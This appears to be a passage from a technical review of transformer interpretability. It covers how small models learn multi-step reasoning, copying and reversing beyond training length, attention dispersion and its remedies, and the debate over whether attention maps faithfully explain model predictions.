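Reordering an attention map to put the facts in chain order would make the important links easier to follow, but it would hide the facts' original positions in the prompt, which are the reason those links fail. Averaging such maps over random prompts would also mix cases in which the model can follow the chain with cases in which it can't.

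### When a model learns one step per layer

A transformer can follow a path with a single layer, instead of climbing one edge per layer, if training lets it write the path from the goal to the root before giving the answer. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer model to do this. A single head is enough to write the path upwards. To write it upwards and then write it in reverse, the model uses one head to find the next node and another to track the direction, which changes at the root.

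Yang and colleagues trained their models on trees in which every node above the leaves had two children. The loss also fell to nearly zero on 1,024 trees of other shapes, in which a node could have up to three children. The proof makes the task easier because each edge enters the model as a single vector that already contains both parent and child. The model therefore doesn't have to learn to combine them, a step that takes up the first layer of Brinkmann and colleagues' model.

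Even without writing out steps, a model doesn't have to climb a tree one edge at a time. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found that models trained on general graphs store, for each node, the set of nodes reachable from it. Merging these sets lets the search distance grow exponentially with the number of layers. This method explained almost all the examples examined, but models still struggled with larger graphs, even when they could write out intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a construction in which each extra layer doubles the distance the model can check before a move. Its proof that training finds the method covers only the two-layer version, with the first layer fixed in advance.

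The size of the vectors may help determine which method a model learns, because a position that merges long partial paths has to hold many numbers. Tian and colleagues varied vector size in three-layer models solving three-step problems. After pairing up the facts, these models have too few layers left to take one step per layer, so they have to merge partial chains.

| Entries per vector | Test accuracy (%) |
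|---|---|
| 64 | 9.6 |
| 128 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 72.2 |
| 512 | 99.6 |
| 1,024 | 99.6 |

A four-layer model, which can take one step per layer, reached almost 100 per cent accuracy on the same problem with vectors of only 128 entries. Brinkmann and colleagues' model also used 128-entry vectors and mostly climbed one edge per layer. This fits the idea that narrow models with enough layers tend to use the slower method, but the two tasks differ, and neither study varied the vector size to test whether a model switches methods.

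The task must also have no easier route to the answer. If each step either keeps a sign or flips it, a model can count the flips and ignore their order. Combining the symmetries of a triangle is harder to shortcut, because a rotation followed by a reflection gives a different result from the same two in reverse order. A triangle has six symmetries, so a chain of six has 6⁶ = 46,656 possible inputs. A model can either apply a table of the 36 possible pairs at each step or memorise the answers to whole chains.

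In an informal experiment on this task, eight-layer transformers trained to predict every token never learned the step-by-step method. Models trained first on only the final answer, then on every token, sometimes learned it. The outcome varied with the random starting weights, and even in a successful model some of the six intermediate results appeared in the same layer. Sharing one set of weights across all layers made the method easier to learn, but only when the models were trained only on the final answer.

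Both kinds of model gave almost perfect answers. The experimenter then erased each intermediate position's vector at the layer where a step-by-step method would need it. This ruined the answers of the model that had learned the steps, but not those of the other model. Erasing the same positions at later layers harmed neither, as expected if the step-by-step model had already passed each result on.

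## Copying and reversing sequences longer than those in training

Copying or reversing a list takes less computation than finding a path through a tree, because each output is one item from the input. Small transformers can learn both tasks at the lengths they train on. On longer lists, they have to pick the right item from more candidates, often at a distance that did not occur in training.

### Correct maps for copying and reversing

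Suppose a decoder-only model receives n items and a separator, then writes its output. The query for the k-th output comes from the token just before it, at position n + k. To copy, the model needs item k, which is n places back. To reverse, it needs item n + 1 − k, which is 2k − 1 places back.

| Output | Copying 4 items | Copying 6 items | Reversing 4 or 6 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 4 back | 6 back | 1 back |
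| second | 4 back | 6 back | 3 back |
| third | 4 back | 6 back | 5 back |
| fourth | 4 back | 6 back | 7 back |

When the columns are in input order, a correct copy map has a diagonal from top left to bottom right, and a correct reverse map has one from top right to bottom left. When the columns are in output order, both maps have a diagonal from top left to bottom right. Other maps can also be correct, for example if an earlier layer has already passed the item's identity to a neighbouring position.

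Longer lists make copying and reversing harder in different ways. A head that has learned to attend four places back can copy only lists of four items. In reversing, the distance from each output back to the item it repeats is the same at every list length, but a longer list adds outputs with larger distances than any in training.

The diagonal can fail by fading, when the right item still has the largest weight in its row but the other items together have most of the total. It can also fail because a wrong item has the largest weight. The right item's weight may be small in both cases, so a researcher has to compare it with the largest weight among the other items to tell the failures apart.

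### How attention disperses

Suppose the right item's score exceeds the scores of n − 1 equal rivals by g. Only differences between scores matter, so the rivals' score can be set to 0 and the right item's to g. The softmax then gives the right item a weight of

e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

The table shows how this weight falls when g is 5, and how large g would have to be to prevent the fall.

| Items | Weight when g = 5 | g needed for a weight of 0.94 |
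|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.7 |

This is attention dispersion. The right item still has about 148 times the weight of each of the other items, whose total weight is larger only because there are more of them. By contrast, if one other item had the same score as the right item, the right item would get at most half the weight, even in a short list.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that adding an item to a softmax row always lowers the weights of the items already there. It also shows that if the scores stay within fixed limits, the row's entropy approaches that of a uniform distribution as the sequence grows.

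A model can keep its attention on the right item in longer sequences if that item's score lead over the others grows with length. The lead needs to grow by only about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length. Because this growth is logarithmic, Scalable-Softmax, an earlier remedy, multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the length.

### When a small weight is enough

An attention weight of 0.13 may be enough for a correct answer, depending on what the other 0.87 contributes. If the list contains 1,000 different items and the OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to, each incorrect item gets a weight below 0.001. The correct item still has the highest logit, so a model that always outputs the most probable token will be correct.

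However, the margin shrinks as the attention weight falls. If full attention to the right item would put its logit 20 above all the others, a weight of 0.13 would put it only about 2.6 above. Against 999 alternatives, this gives the right item a probability of about 1 per cent, so a model that samples its output would nearly always be wrong. Other signals in the residual stream, such as the current token's own vector, don't shrink with the weight and could also overwhelm the margin.

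In a list with only two symbols, the contributions of items other than the correct one add up. Suppose the correct item is a 0. If the other 999 items are evenly divided between 0s and 1s, their contributions nearly cancel and the model correctly outputs 0. If 85 per cent of them are 1s, the 1s have a total weight of about 0.74 and the model outputs 1.

An attention weight above 0.5 on the correct position guarantees the right answer for any binary string, provided the two symbols affect the logits equally and in opposite directions. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this condition to prove that a one-layer model they designed can copy binary strings.

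### Normalising the output of attention

If dispersion has only weakened the signal, a model can restore it after the head has mixed the values. Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, using models that had to predict the tokens missing from the input. In the simplest version, a head attends equally to all s input tokens, so each token's contribution is divided by s.

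They prove that such a model can remain correct at every length while its margin shrinks. If, at lengths 1 and 2, the logits of missing tokens exceed those of present tokens by more than C, and the model meets a further balance condition, the guaranteed margin is 2C/s at length s, or C/10 at 20 tokens.

RMSNorm fixes this by dividing a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The vectors (0.6, −0.8) and (0.06, −0.08) give the same result, so the division by s no longer matters. In the experiments, models with some form of normalisation after attention handled longer inputs well if they had trained on inputs of at least three tokens.

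Normalising after attention also helped on a task in which only one item matters. The models had to find the highest-priority item in a set and report its class. They trained on sets of 5 to 16 items, and the benefit increased with the size of the test sets.

The normalisation acts on the mixed values, so it doesn't sharpen the attention weights. A model with a dispersed attention map could therefore still work. Normalisation also can't correct the direction of a vector, so in the two-symbol example with mostly 1s, it would make the model more confident in the wrong answer. Zsámboki and colleagues didn't test copying or reversing. Nearly all the attended items in those tasks are irrelevant, so normalisation would probably help only if the irrelevant items' contributions largely cancelled.

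### Giving irrelevant items no weight

Vasylenko and colleagues instead replace the softmax with α-entmax, which can give an item a weight of exactly zero. For an item with score z, the weight is

max(0, (α − 1)z − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

where the threshold τ takes the value that makes the row sum to 1. They used α = 1.5, so the weight is the square of z/2 − τ, or zero if that difference is negative.

In the earlier example, the right item has a score of 5 and the other items have scores of 0. The threshold is then 1.5, so the right item gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0, however many there are. The same happens whenever the right item's score is at least 2 higher than the others. If it is only 1 higher, the right item's weight falls from 0.53 among 10 items to 0.28 among 1,000, but stays above 0.25 for any number of items. Softmax would give it a weight of 0.23 among 10 items and 0.003 among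 1,000.

The disadvantage is that the right item can also fall below the threshold, and then the head passes on nothing from it. This becomes more likely in long sequences, where chance produces more extreme scores among the rivals. The adaptive version, ASEntmax, therefore multiplies the scores by

δ + β(log n)^γ

Each head computes β and γ from the querying token's vector. A positive γ makes attention sharper as the sequence grows, and a negative one makes it less sharp.

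Vasylenko and colleagues trained small decoder-only models on sequences of 64 items. The models had two layers for copying and sorting, and six for reversing. The table shows the percentage of longer sequences that the models got entirely right. All the methods scored 100 per cent at the training length.

| Task and length | Softmax | Scalable-Softmax | Fixed sparse | Adaptive sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
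| Reverse, 96 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse, 128 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.0 | 99.8 |
| Reverse, 256 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 | 96.4 |
| Reverse, 512 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.7 |
| Copy, 512 | 99.9 | 99.9 | – | 99.7 |
| Copy, 4,096 | 85.5 | 95.8 | – | 86.6 |
| Sort, 128 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Sort, 256 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 79.7 |
| Sort, 512 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(The published copying figures for the fixed sparse method repeat its reversing figures, probably by mistake, so the table omits them.)

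At four times the training length, the adaptive method reversed 96.4 per cent of sequences correctly and softmax reversed none. Dispersion alone doesn't explain this difference. The softmax model copied 85.5 per cent of sequences correctly at 64 times the training length, where far more items competed for attention than when the reversing model failed. Scalable-Softmax, which counteracts dispersion directly, also reversed no sequences of 128 items.

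Another method in the same experiment attended only to the 32 highest-scoring items. With a lead of 5, the right item's weight would never fall below about 0.83, provided it was among the 32. Yet this method copied 26.7 per cent of 512-item sequences correctly, while softmax copied 99.9 per cent. The first method's heads may have selected the wrong 32 items, or may have needed information from more than 32.

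A score of zero can also exaggerate the failure, because errors accumulate over a long sequence. A model that got 95 per cent of items right would produce almost no fully correct sequences of 128 items, but its attention map could still have a fairly clear diagonal.

Every method failed completely on sorting at eight times the training length. Gatmiry and colleagues' two-stage models sorted lists 16 times the training length, so this isn't a general limit of transformers. Sparse attention removes weight from low-scoring items, but it doesn't ensure that the right item has the highest score.

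The adaptive method also helped larger models with a simpler retrieval task. Vasylenko and colleagues trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, then tested whether they could find a passkey in texts of about 16,000 tokens. The adaptive model found it 97.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.2 per cent for Scalable-Softmax, 1.2 per cent for the fixed sparse method and 0.8 per cent for softmax. On a harder version with about 8,000 tokens, the adaptive model's success rate was only 25.4 per cent, but this was still the best result.

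### Frontier models and repeated text

Wen and colleagues tested exact copying in five large language models in June 2026: Qwen3.6 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to copy strings made up of two symbols, with lengths from 128 to 4,095, or turn 200 to 500 comma-separated numbers into a Python list. All five failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and accuracy often dropped well below 50 per cent as the inputs grew longer. Gemini used its low thinking setting, and DeepSeek and Qwen had thinking turned off, so the results may underestimate what these models can do.

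The researchers deliberately used repetitive inputs. They built one kind of string by starting with a single symbol and repeatedly placing a random symbol between two copies of the string so far. For example, 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. Many of the number lists came from periodic signals.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the models combine two copying methods. One works out the position of the next symbol. The other matches the last few symbols written with the same symbols in the input, then copies what follows, as induction heads do. Suppose a model is copying 0 1 1 0 1 0 and has written the first five symbols. The last two, 0 1, occur twice in the input, followed once by 1 and once by 0. The last three, 1 0 1, occur only once, so matching them gives the correct next symbol, 0.

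In a random binary string of 1,000 symbols, the matched substring must be about 20 symbols long before duplicates become unlikely. If the string is one short block repeated many times, matching works only when the matched substring includes an irregularity.

To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, the researchers built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols and then flipping some at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen were less accurate when more of the blocks remained intact.

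This is good evidence that repetition itself makes copying harder, but weaker evidence about attention, because a model could make the same errors by continuing the regular pattern where symbols were flipped, or by miscounting the blocks.

### A position pattern that breaks

To examine attention, Wen and colleagues trained small transformers to copy binary strings of 1 to 100 symbols. Models trained on evenly mixed strings copied them perfectly but did poorly when one symbol was much more common. They take this as a sign of context matching. A head that put much of its attention weight on competing positions would also do poorly on these uneven strings, because the contributions from those positions would no longer cancel.

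Training on unbalanced strings made the models almost perfect on every kind of string tested at these lengths. But none of the four standard ways of handling position let the models generalise to longer strings. One of the four was RoPE (rotary position encoding), which most current language models use. It rotates the queries and keys so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens.

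Wen and colleagues then drew attention maps for a two-layer RoPE model on strings it had copied incorrectly. In the first layer, many positions attended to the markers around the boundary between the input and the copy. These weights form vertical stripes when the queries are rows, though the researchers describe them as horizontal. Because the markers are in fixed places in the prompt, they could help the model track its progress. Other first-layer weights fell at fixed distances from the query, forming diagonals, and could gather the local context needed for matching.

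The second-layer head has to find the right item. On a string of 100 symbols that the model got wrong, this head attended to the correct positions but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby. On a string longer than any in training, the stripes in the first layer's attention pattern became discontinuous once the copy passed the training range, and eventually stopped.

The break in position tracking is unlikely to be just a by-product of an error elsewhere in the model. The first layer computes its queries and keys directly from the tokens and their positions, and the tokens are the same two symbols and markers at every length. Longer sequences change only the distances between items and the number of items that share the attention weight. Position tracking therefore changes before the second layer selects an item.

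The broken stripes plausibly explain the wrong output, but the maps don't establish that they cause it. Wen and colleagues didn't remove or patch any heads, and both examples are failed copies, so correct copies might contain some of the same stray weights. To test their explanation, a researcher could restore the stripes beyond 100 symbols and see whether the second head attends to the right item again. Forcing the head to attend to that item would show whether the rest of the model still works.

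### Changing how the model represents position

Wen and colleagues also changed the position encoding so that the distance to the item to be copied no longer depends on the string's length. Their method, 2D-RoPE, starts a new row at each line break and gives every token a row and column number. If the input and its copy are on consecutive lines, each item is one row above its copy, and the column offset between them is the same for every length. Random labels, as in the coloured-shapes experiments, are another way to avoid the dependence on length.

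After training on strings of up to 100 symbols, one-layer models with 2D-RoPE perfectly copied strings about 1,000 times as long, and twelve-layer models perfectly copied strings up to about 100 times as long. These models still used the softmax. By the dispersion formula, a weight of 0.5 among 100,000 items requires a score lead of about 11.5, so dispersion doesn't rule out copying at this length if the model learns large enough differences in score.

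A one-layer model provably can't copy every binary string of up to five symbols if its position encoding depends only on distance along a single line. A two-layer model with RoPE can copy much longer strings, up to a limit set by the size of its weights. The twelve-layer RoPE models therefore probably failed because training didn't find a suitable method, rather than because none existed.

Larger language models showed the same advantage. Wen and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text, then fine-tuned them to copy unbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 symbols.

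| String length | Accuracy with RoPE (%) | Accuracy with 2D-RoPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 2,000 | 26.8 | 100.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.0 | 92.0 |
| 8,000 | 0.0 | 61.8 |

A control experiment with smaller language models replaced the line break between the input and the copy with an asterisk. This put both strings on the same row, and 2D-RoPE lost most or all of its advantage on longer strings. The loss makes it much more likely that the improvement came from aligning the columns. A version that learns where to start new rows still generalised.

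These results show that making the right item easier to locate can be enough to fix copying. But a model trained with a new position encoding may learn a different method, so its success doesn't establish that the ordinary RoPE models failed in the way the maps suggest. The same applies to the sparse-attention experiments. Changing the rule in a trained model, with its other weights fixed, would be a more direct test of what went wrong in that model.

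Placing the input and output on a two-row grid helps with copying but may make reversing harder. In a list of length n, the k-th output is in column k and the item it needs is in column n + 1 − k (ignoring any fixed shift from the prompt). The difference between these columns, n + 1 − 2k, depends on the length of the list, whereas the distance along a single line is 2k − 1 at every length. This is a prediction, because Wen and colleagues tested only copying.

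Experiments on other tasks also suggest that no position encoding is best for everything. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained models of three sizes with nine encodings on inputs of size 8 to 32, and tested them on inputs up to size 256. No encoding generalised on every task. On a single induction step, which context-based copying repeats for each output, only 5 of the 27 combinations of encoding and model size generalised to the longest inputs.

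## Correct models whose attention patterns mislead

A correct model can have an attention map that poorly explains how it works, whereas in the failed copies in the previous section, a broken attention pattern accompanied a wrong answer. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of brackets. Models with nearly perfect accuracy had very different maps, and some of the tidiest maps had no apparent connection with the task. Myopic methods examine one component, such as a single head's map, without the rest of the model.

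### Matching brackets with a stack

The strings contain brackets of several types, and each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed bracket. For example, ( [ ] ) is valid and ( [ ) ] is not. Such strings form a Dyck language. Wen, Liu and colleagues limited the depth, the number of brackets open at once. Their main experiments used two types of bracket and a maximum depth of 4.

Suppose the model has received `( [ ] [`. The round bracket and the last square bracket are still open, so the next closing bracket has to be `]`. A programmer would track open brackets with a stack, adding each one to the top when it opens and removing it when it closes. In a transformer, the obvious counterpart is a head that attends to the last bracket still open. Earlier researchers had seen this pattern in trained models and had also designed weights by hand to produce it.

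The table shows three possible rows of attention weights for the last position, including a token that marks the start of the string.

| Pattern | start | ( | [ | ] | [ | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-like | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Mostly closing brackets | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Only the first row looks like a solution, but a model can predict the right bracket with any of the three.

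### How matched brackets cancel

Wen, Liu and colleagues analysed two-layer transformers in which the first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth. The second layer can then find the open brackets by cancelling out the closed ones.

Let r₁ be the value of a round bracket opened at depth 1, s₂ that of a square bracket opened at depth 2, and r₃ that of a round bracket opened at depth 3. Each closing bracket has the opposite value to the bracket it closes, and the start token has a value of zero. With uniform weights, the head's output is

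(r₁ + s₂ − s₂ + s₂ + r₃ − r₃) / 7 = (r₁ + s₂) / 7

Only the two open brackets remain. The MLP can detect that the deeper one is square and predict `]`. The division by 7 doesn't matter, because a normalisation step after attention rescales the vector.

In the third row of the table, closing brackets get twice as much weight as the others. The same method works if their values are half as long. The output is then (r₁ + s₂)/9, which becomes the same vector after normalisation. In general, a matched pair cancels if

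exp(a) v + exp(b) w = 0

where a and v are the attention score and value of the opening bracket, and b and w are those of the closing bracket. The attention map shows only the effect of the scores, so a reader can't tell from it whether the pairs cancel.

Wen, Liu and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can make the best possible predictions at every length only if all matched pairs cancel. If a pair leaves a small remainder, inserting the pair many times makes the remainder grow, while the contribution of the open brackets stays the same. The remainder may do no harm in short strings, but in long enough ones it dominates after normalisation, and the model can't determine whether the last open bracket is round or square.

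Uniform attention meets this condition, and when the researchers fixed the attention as uniform, the models predicted the strings with over 99 per cent accuracy. The models needed the start token because, without it, a uniform average would be the same for a string of brackets and for that string written twice, although the second can have twice as many unclosed brackets.

The theory has two limitations. First, the simplified first layer gives both square opening brackets in the example the same output, so the second layer has to give them equal weight and can't produce the stack-like row, though less restricted models could use either method. Second, the researchers prove that approximate cancellation is necessary at a finite length only for models with an extremely small loss. For two types of bracket and a depth of 4, with opening and closing brackets equally likely where both are allowed,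 the loss would have to be below 10⁻³⁹ at the shortest length the theorem covers. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theory of what trained models do.

### What the trained models learned

The trained models had two layers with one head each and learned from strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy on strings like those in training. Their second-layer attention maps were usually not stack-like, and varied with the random starting weights, the learning rate and the position encoding.

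Wen, Liu and colleagues measured the difference between two attention maps by adding up the squared differences between their weights. For one string and 40 random initialisations, the average difference was 2.20 with a position encoding and 2.27 without one. Completely random maps differed by 2.85 on average, so the trained maps were only a little more alike.

When the researchers fixed the first layer's output to a simple code for type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24. They suggest that this restriction guided training towards similar solutions. The restriction also made the attention maps easier to compare, because each column then held the same information in every model. When models learn different first layers, the same second-layer attention weight can apply to different information.

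Although the models did well at the training lengths, they were much less reliable on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Wen, Liu and colleagues then trained models with a penalty for any change in predictions when they put matched brackets in front of a string. This reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on long strings. Among the models trained without the penalty, those with greater imbalance tended to be less accurate at these lengths.

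The measure of imbalance combines attention scores with values, which may be why it was more useful here than resemblance to a stack. Attention patterns alone can sometimes be informative, as in the bracket classifiers that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues studied, but the researchers made their predictions by comparing many trained models.

### Copying without moving any information

Wen, Liu and colleagues also trained models to copy strings of brackets. A four-layer model was over 96 per cent accurate, and several of its attention maps looked orderly. One layer attended to particular types of bracket, another attended to closing brackets, and the last didn't attend to one type at all. None of these patterns explains how the model copied an opening bracket it didn't attend to. A one-layer model with over 90 per cent accuracy also seemed to attend only to closing brackets.

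The residual stream offers a simple explanation. In this task, the model outputs each bracket at its input position, so the information doesn't have to move between positions. If the layers' additions don't obscure the bracket's own vector, the unembedding matrix can recover the bracket at the end, so the attention heads could attend almost anywhere.

This differs from the copying tasks in the previous section, where the output came after the input, so attention had to move each symbol to a later position.

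The researchers propose the residual stream as one possible route, along with the MLPs and value matrices, but they didn't test which route the models used. Removing the heads' outputs would be a simple test. If accuracy stayed high, attention to closing brackets would be unnecessary for copying. If it fell, the heads might be helping in a way that the attention maps don't show, or later layers might depend on the heads' usual output.

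Another four-layer model had some heads that attended to closing brackets and others in which each position attended to itself. The self-attending heads may be just as dispensable as the others, because the residual stream at each position already holds that position's bracket. A reader would probably still accept them as the explanation, since their attention pattern is a clean diagonal and could solve the task.

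Wen, Liu and colleagues also prove that models with identical attention maps can behave completely differently. Setting a transformer's final output weights to zero makes it produce the same output for every input, whatever its query and key weights. They prove a similar result for inspecting a single weight matrix. Setting different weights of a large random transformer to zero can yield two models that compute different functions, even though the chosen matrix is the same in both. The proofs show that such models exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them.

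Evidence is mixed on whether heads with readable patterns are more important in larger models. According to Wen, Liu and colleagues, one study removed heads individually from BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and found that the most important head in a layer was usually hard to interpret. Another study removed heads gradually while the rest of the model adapted, and found that most of the surviving heads had recognisable functions. The results may differ because the first method leaves redundant heads fixed, while the second lets them adapt to perform one another's functions.

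### Jain and Wallace's tests

Researchers had already debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly using recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text word by word, carrying forward a summary of what it has read. The models in this debate usually read the text in both directions, then used a single attention layer to combine the results into one vector for the prediction.

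Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights show which words are responsible for a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. They used two other measures, the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and the change in the prediction when a word is removed.

The table gives the average rank correlation between the attention weights and these measures. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The averaging models process each word separately before attention combines them. For the first three tasks, the figures are for texts in the named class.

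| Task | Recurrent model, gradient | Recurrent model, word removal | Averaging model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Sports posts, hockey | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Medical notes, diabetes | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Questions that need two facts | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that weak agreement doesn't establish that the attention weights are wrong, because neither of the other measures is a perfect guide to the model's computation. Their comparison with averaging models is more informative. Attention agreed with the gradient much better in those models, where each position held information about only one word.

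They also tested whether different attention weights would change the prediction. They kept the vectors from the recurrent network fixed, shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave almost the same prediction.

In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Jain and Wallace found other weights that favoured "was" and gave the same probability. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The model's final step would have given the same answer with the weight elsewhere, even though a heat map that highlights "waste" looks like a good explanation.

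### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the test of alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned along with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights.

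Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that another explanation can exist without making the first one false. The film reviews in the dataset average 179 words, and the classifier reduces each review to one number. Many sets of attention weights can produce the same number, especially if the search for alternatives is run separately for each review.

They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training models with uniform attention weights. This lowered the F1 score only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the sports posts, and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. We can learn little about attention by changing the weights in such tasks, because the model hardly needs it. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so learned attention was more useful there.

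Next, they trained eight models from different random starts to see how much attention weights vary between ordinary models. The weights differed considerably for notes without a diabetes diagnosis, so Jain and Wallace's very different weights are less surprising there. The weights were much more stable on short sentences labelled by sentiment.

Their third test used the weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word separately. If a word gets a high weight only because the recurrent network has stored information from elsewhere at its position, the weight shouldn't help this model. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores with weights from different sources.

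| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Short sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights were the most useful in all three tasks, so they evidently picked out words that were informative in themselves. This counts against the view that the weights were arbitrary, though it doesn't show how the model used those words.

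The adversary in the last row was a complete model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to match the original model's predictions with different attention weights. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. Trained models can therefore reach the same answers with different attention, as Jain and Wallace had suspected. But a single model that had to handle every review couldn't change its weights as freely as their separate searches had suggested.

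Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a model's output depends on the kind of explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to people, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its output. Attention to "waste" in a negative review is plausible even if other weights would produce the same prediction. The sorting models' attention maps are also plausible, but only interventions can show whether they are faithful.

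### What carries over to transformers

The numerical results don't transfer directly to sorting transformers. Most of the classifiers in the dispute had one attention layer and chose between two labels, whereas a sorting transformer chooses among dozens of numbers at every step. Moving attention weight from the right number to another would usually change the sorting transformer's output, as happened when Gatmiry and colleagues redirected the second head in their two-stage models.

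The possibility of alternative weights does carry over, and in long sequences it follows from simple algebra. Suppose each value vector has one entry, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give an output of 2. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, cite a proof that different weights can give the same output whenever a sequence has more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries. BERT's heads have 64 entries, so they limited their analysis to texts of up to 64 tokens.

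Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here. A transformer computes its weights with the QK circuit, which may be unable to produce an alternative that the algebra allows. Setting the weights by hand therefore shows what the rest of the model does with them, but not how the model might have produced them. The bracket models passed Wiegreffe and Pinter's check for uniform attention with over 99 per cent accuracy, which is a reason not to read much into any particular pattern on that task.

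The strongest link between the two kinds of model is the mixing of information before attention. In *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, Amini and Kosseim (2022) studied this by training adversaries on artificial reviews. Their score divides the change in the predictions by the change in the attention weights, each measured as a share of its maximum. It is close to 0 if the weights can change without affecting the predictions.

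When one word in each review revealed the answer and every other word was "something", the score was 0.82 for a model that processed words separately and 0.03 for a recurrent model. The recurrent model could pass the revealing word's information to other positions, so the adversary could attend to those instead. The separate-word model's score fell to about 0.5 with two informative words and almost to zero when three quarters of the words were informative, because the adversary had more informative words to choose from.

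Each transformer layer can pass information between positions, so only the first layer's attention map shows attention to vectors that each represent a single token.

### How two layers mix information

Suppose a transformer has three positions. In the first layer, positions 1 and 2 each attend only to themselves. Position 3 attends to positions 1, 2 and 3 with weights of 0.8, 0 and 0.2 in the first layer, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in the second.

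The second map suggests that position 3 mostly uses its own token. But if each layer replaced the old vectors with its output, 80 per cent of the content at position 3 would already have come from position 1. Multiplying the maps gives the shares of the original tokens:

0.1 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.8 × (0.8, 0, 0.2) = (0.74, 0.10, 0.16)

Position 1 now has the largest share, although its weight in the last layer was only 0.1.

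In a real transformer, the residual stream also preserves the old vector. A common way to account for this is to average each map with the identity matrix, in which every position gives all its weight to itself. The rows for position 3 become (0.4, 0, 0.6) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), and their combined result is (0.41, 0.05, 0.54), so position 3's own token again has the largest share.

Pascual and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT on 1,800 pairs of sentences. They used gradients to estimate how much each vector contributes to a head's output. When they traced the output back only to the head's input vectors, the correlation between these estimates and the attention weights was above 0.85 for 90 per cent of heads.

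Attention patterns did not match how much the original tokens contributed to the output. Heads in early layers attended mostly to earlier positions, and heads in later layers to later ones. But the earlier and later original tokens contributed more evenly, especially after layer 4, because later positions already contained information from earlier tokens. An attention map can therefore accurately show which positions a head draws on directly and still be a poor guide to which original tokens supplied the information.

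### Attention rollout and attention flow

*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews two methods by Abnar and Zuidema that combine attention maps across layers. Attention rollout multiplies the maps, as in the example. Attention flow treats the transformer as a network of pipes whose capacities are the attention weights, and calculates the most that could flow between an original token and the final position.

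In the example with averaged maps, position 1 has two routes to the final vector at position 3. The route through position 3 in the first layer has capacities of 0.4 and 0.9, so it can carry 0.4. The route that stays at position 1 until the second layer can carry 0.05, so the total flow is 0.45. Rollout instead multiplies the weights along the first route, which gives 0.36, and adds the same 0.05, for a total of 0.41.

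| Method | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last map alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product of the maps | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Rollout, half from the residual stream | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
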